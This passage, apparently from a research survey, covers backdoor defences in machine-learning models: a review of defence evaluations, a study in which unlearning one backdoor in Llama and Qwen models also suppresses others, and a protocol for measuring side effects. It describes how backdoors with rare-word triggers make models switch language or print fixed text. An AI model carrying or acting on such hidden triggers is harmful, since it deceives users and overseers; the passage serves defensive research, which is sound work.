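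Results for one defence may not carry over to other models or attacks. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images, and only about 20% on the more demanding ImageNet-1K. Most papers considered only attacks that change labels, and very few considered an attacker who knows about the defence. The team also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which the effectiveness of the defences varied substantially with the test setup.

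The review also found that papers report too little about how defences behave when there is no attack. Users who don't know whether a model is backdoored need this information because, if most models are clean, routine backdoor removal will do most of its damage to models without a backdoor.

### Removing one backdoor can weaken others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tested whether removing a known backdoor also affects unknown ones, using six models that each contained several backdoors. The backdoors made the model switch language, describe something positive or negative, print a fixed sentence, or write entirely in upper or lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

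To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text. In 1% of the examples, they inserted that backdoor's trigger but kept the normal continuation, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. They then tested all the other triggers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers didn't suppress it, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. This control also shows that brief clean training doesn't always remove a backdoor, although Kandpal and colleagues removed a different kind of backdoor by training for more steps.

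Backdoors that print a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other types, but removing them weakened some of those other types, so the effect does not always work in both directions. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner achieved its high detection rate on fixed-output backdoors, so scanning and removal might complement each other.

The researchers suggest that removal carries over when two backdoors require similar changes to the model. They measure how much each removal changes the output of every internal component, then compare the two sets of changes:

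Distance between removals A and B = sum over components of |average change from A − average change from B|

Suppose removal A changes two components by 3 and 1, and removal B changes them by 2 and 1.5. The distance is 1 + 0.5, or 1.5. The measure compares only the size of the changes, so it could be zero even if the removals changed a component in opposite directions. A small distance is therefore consistent with a shared mechanism but doesn't prove one.

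A developer could use this effect by planting harmless backdoors and later removing them, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) pursues a similar idea. One concern is that an attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the developer's than the backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* had with each other. Those backdoors had similar triggers, and in the Qwen and Llama models the researchers planted all of them in the same way. However, removal also carried over between backdoors planted at different stages of training, which partly addresses this concern.

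### A test protocol for researchers with a clean model

Researchers who have the trigger and can train clean models can measure side effects directly:

1. Train several clean and several backdoored models, ideally five of each, with the same settings and amount of training. Use a different random seed for each model in a group.
2. Choose the tasks, prompts and scores before testing. Include the target task, a similar task, an unrelated classification task and a task that produces longer text, such as translation.
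3. Give every model the same inputs without the trigger, with the trigger, and with a harmless word in the same position.
4. For each task, calculate the loss without the trigger and the spread due to the backdoor, subtracting the trigger's effect on the clean models.
5. Save every answer. Count how many answers change and towards which labels, and read a sample of the longer outputs.
6. Repeat the tests with parts of the trigger, synonyms and, for multilingual models, translations.
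7. When testing a defence, apply it to the clean models as well, and repeat all the measurements afterwards.

Spread combines four scores, so it takes more inputs to measure than a simple difference in accuracy. If all four accuracies are close to p, the number of inputs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a spread of d at the usual 5% significance level is about:

n = 4p(1 − p) × (2.8 ÷ d)²

At 90% accuracy, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points takes about 7,000 inputs, and detecting 5 points takes about 1,100. A paired analysis will usually need fewer. The formula does not account for variation between training runs.
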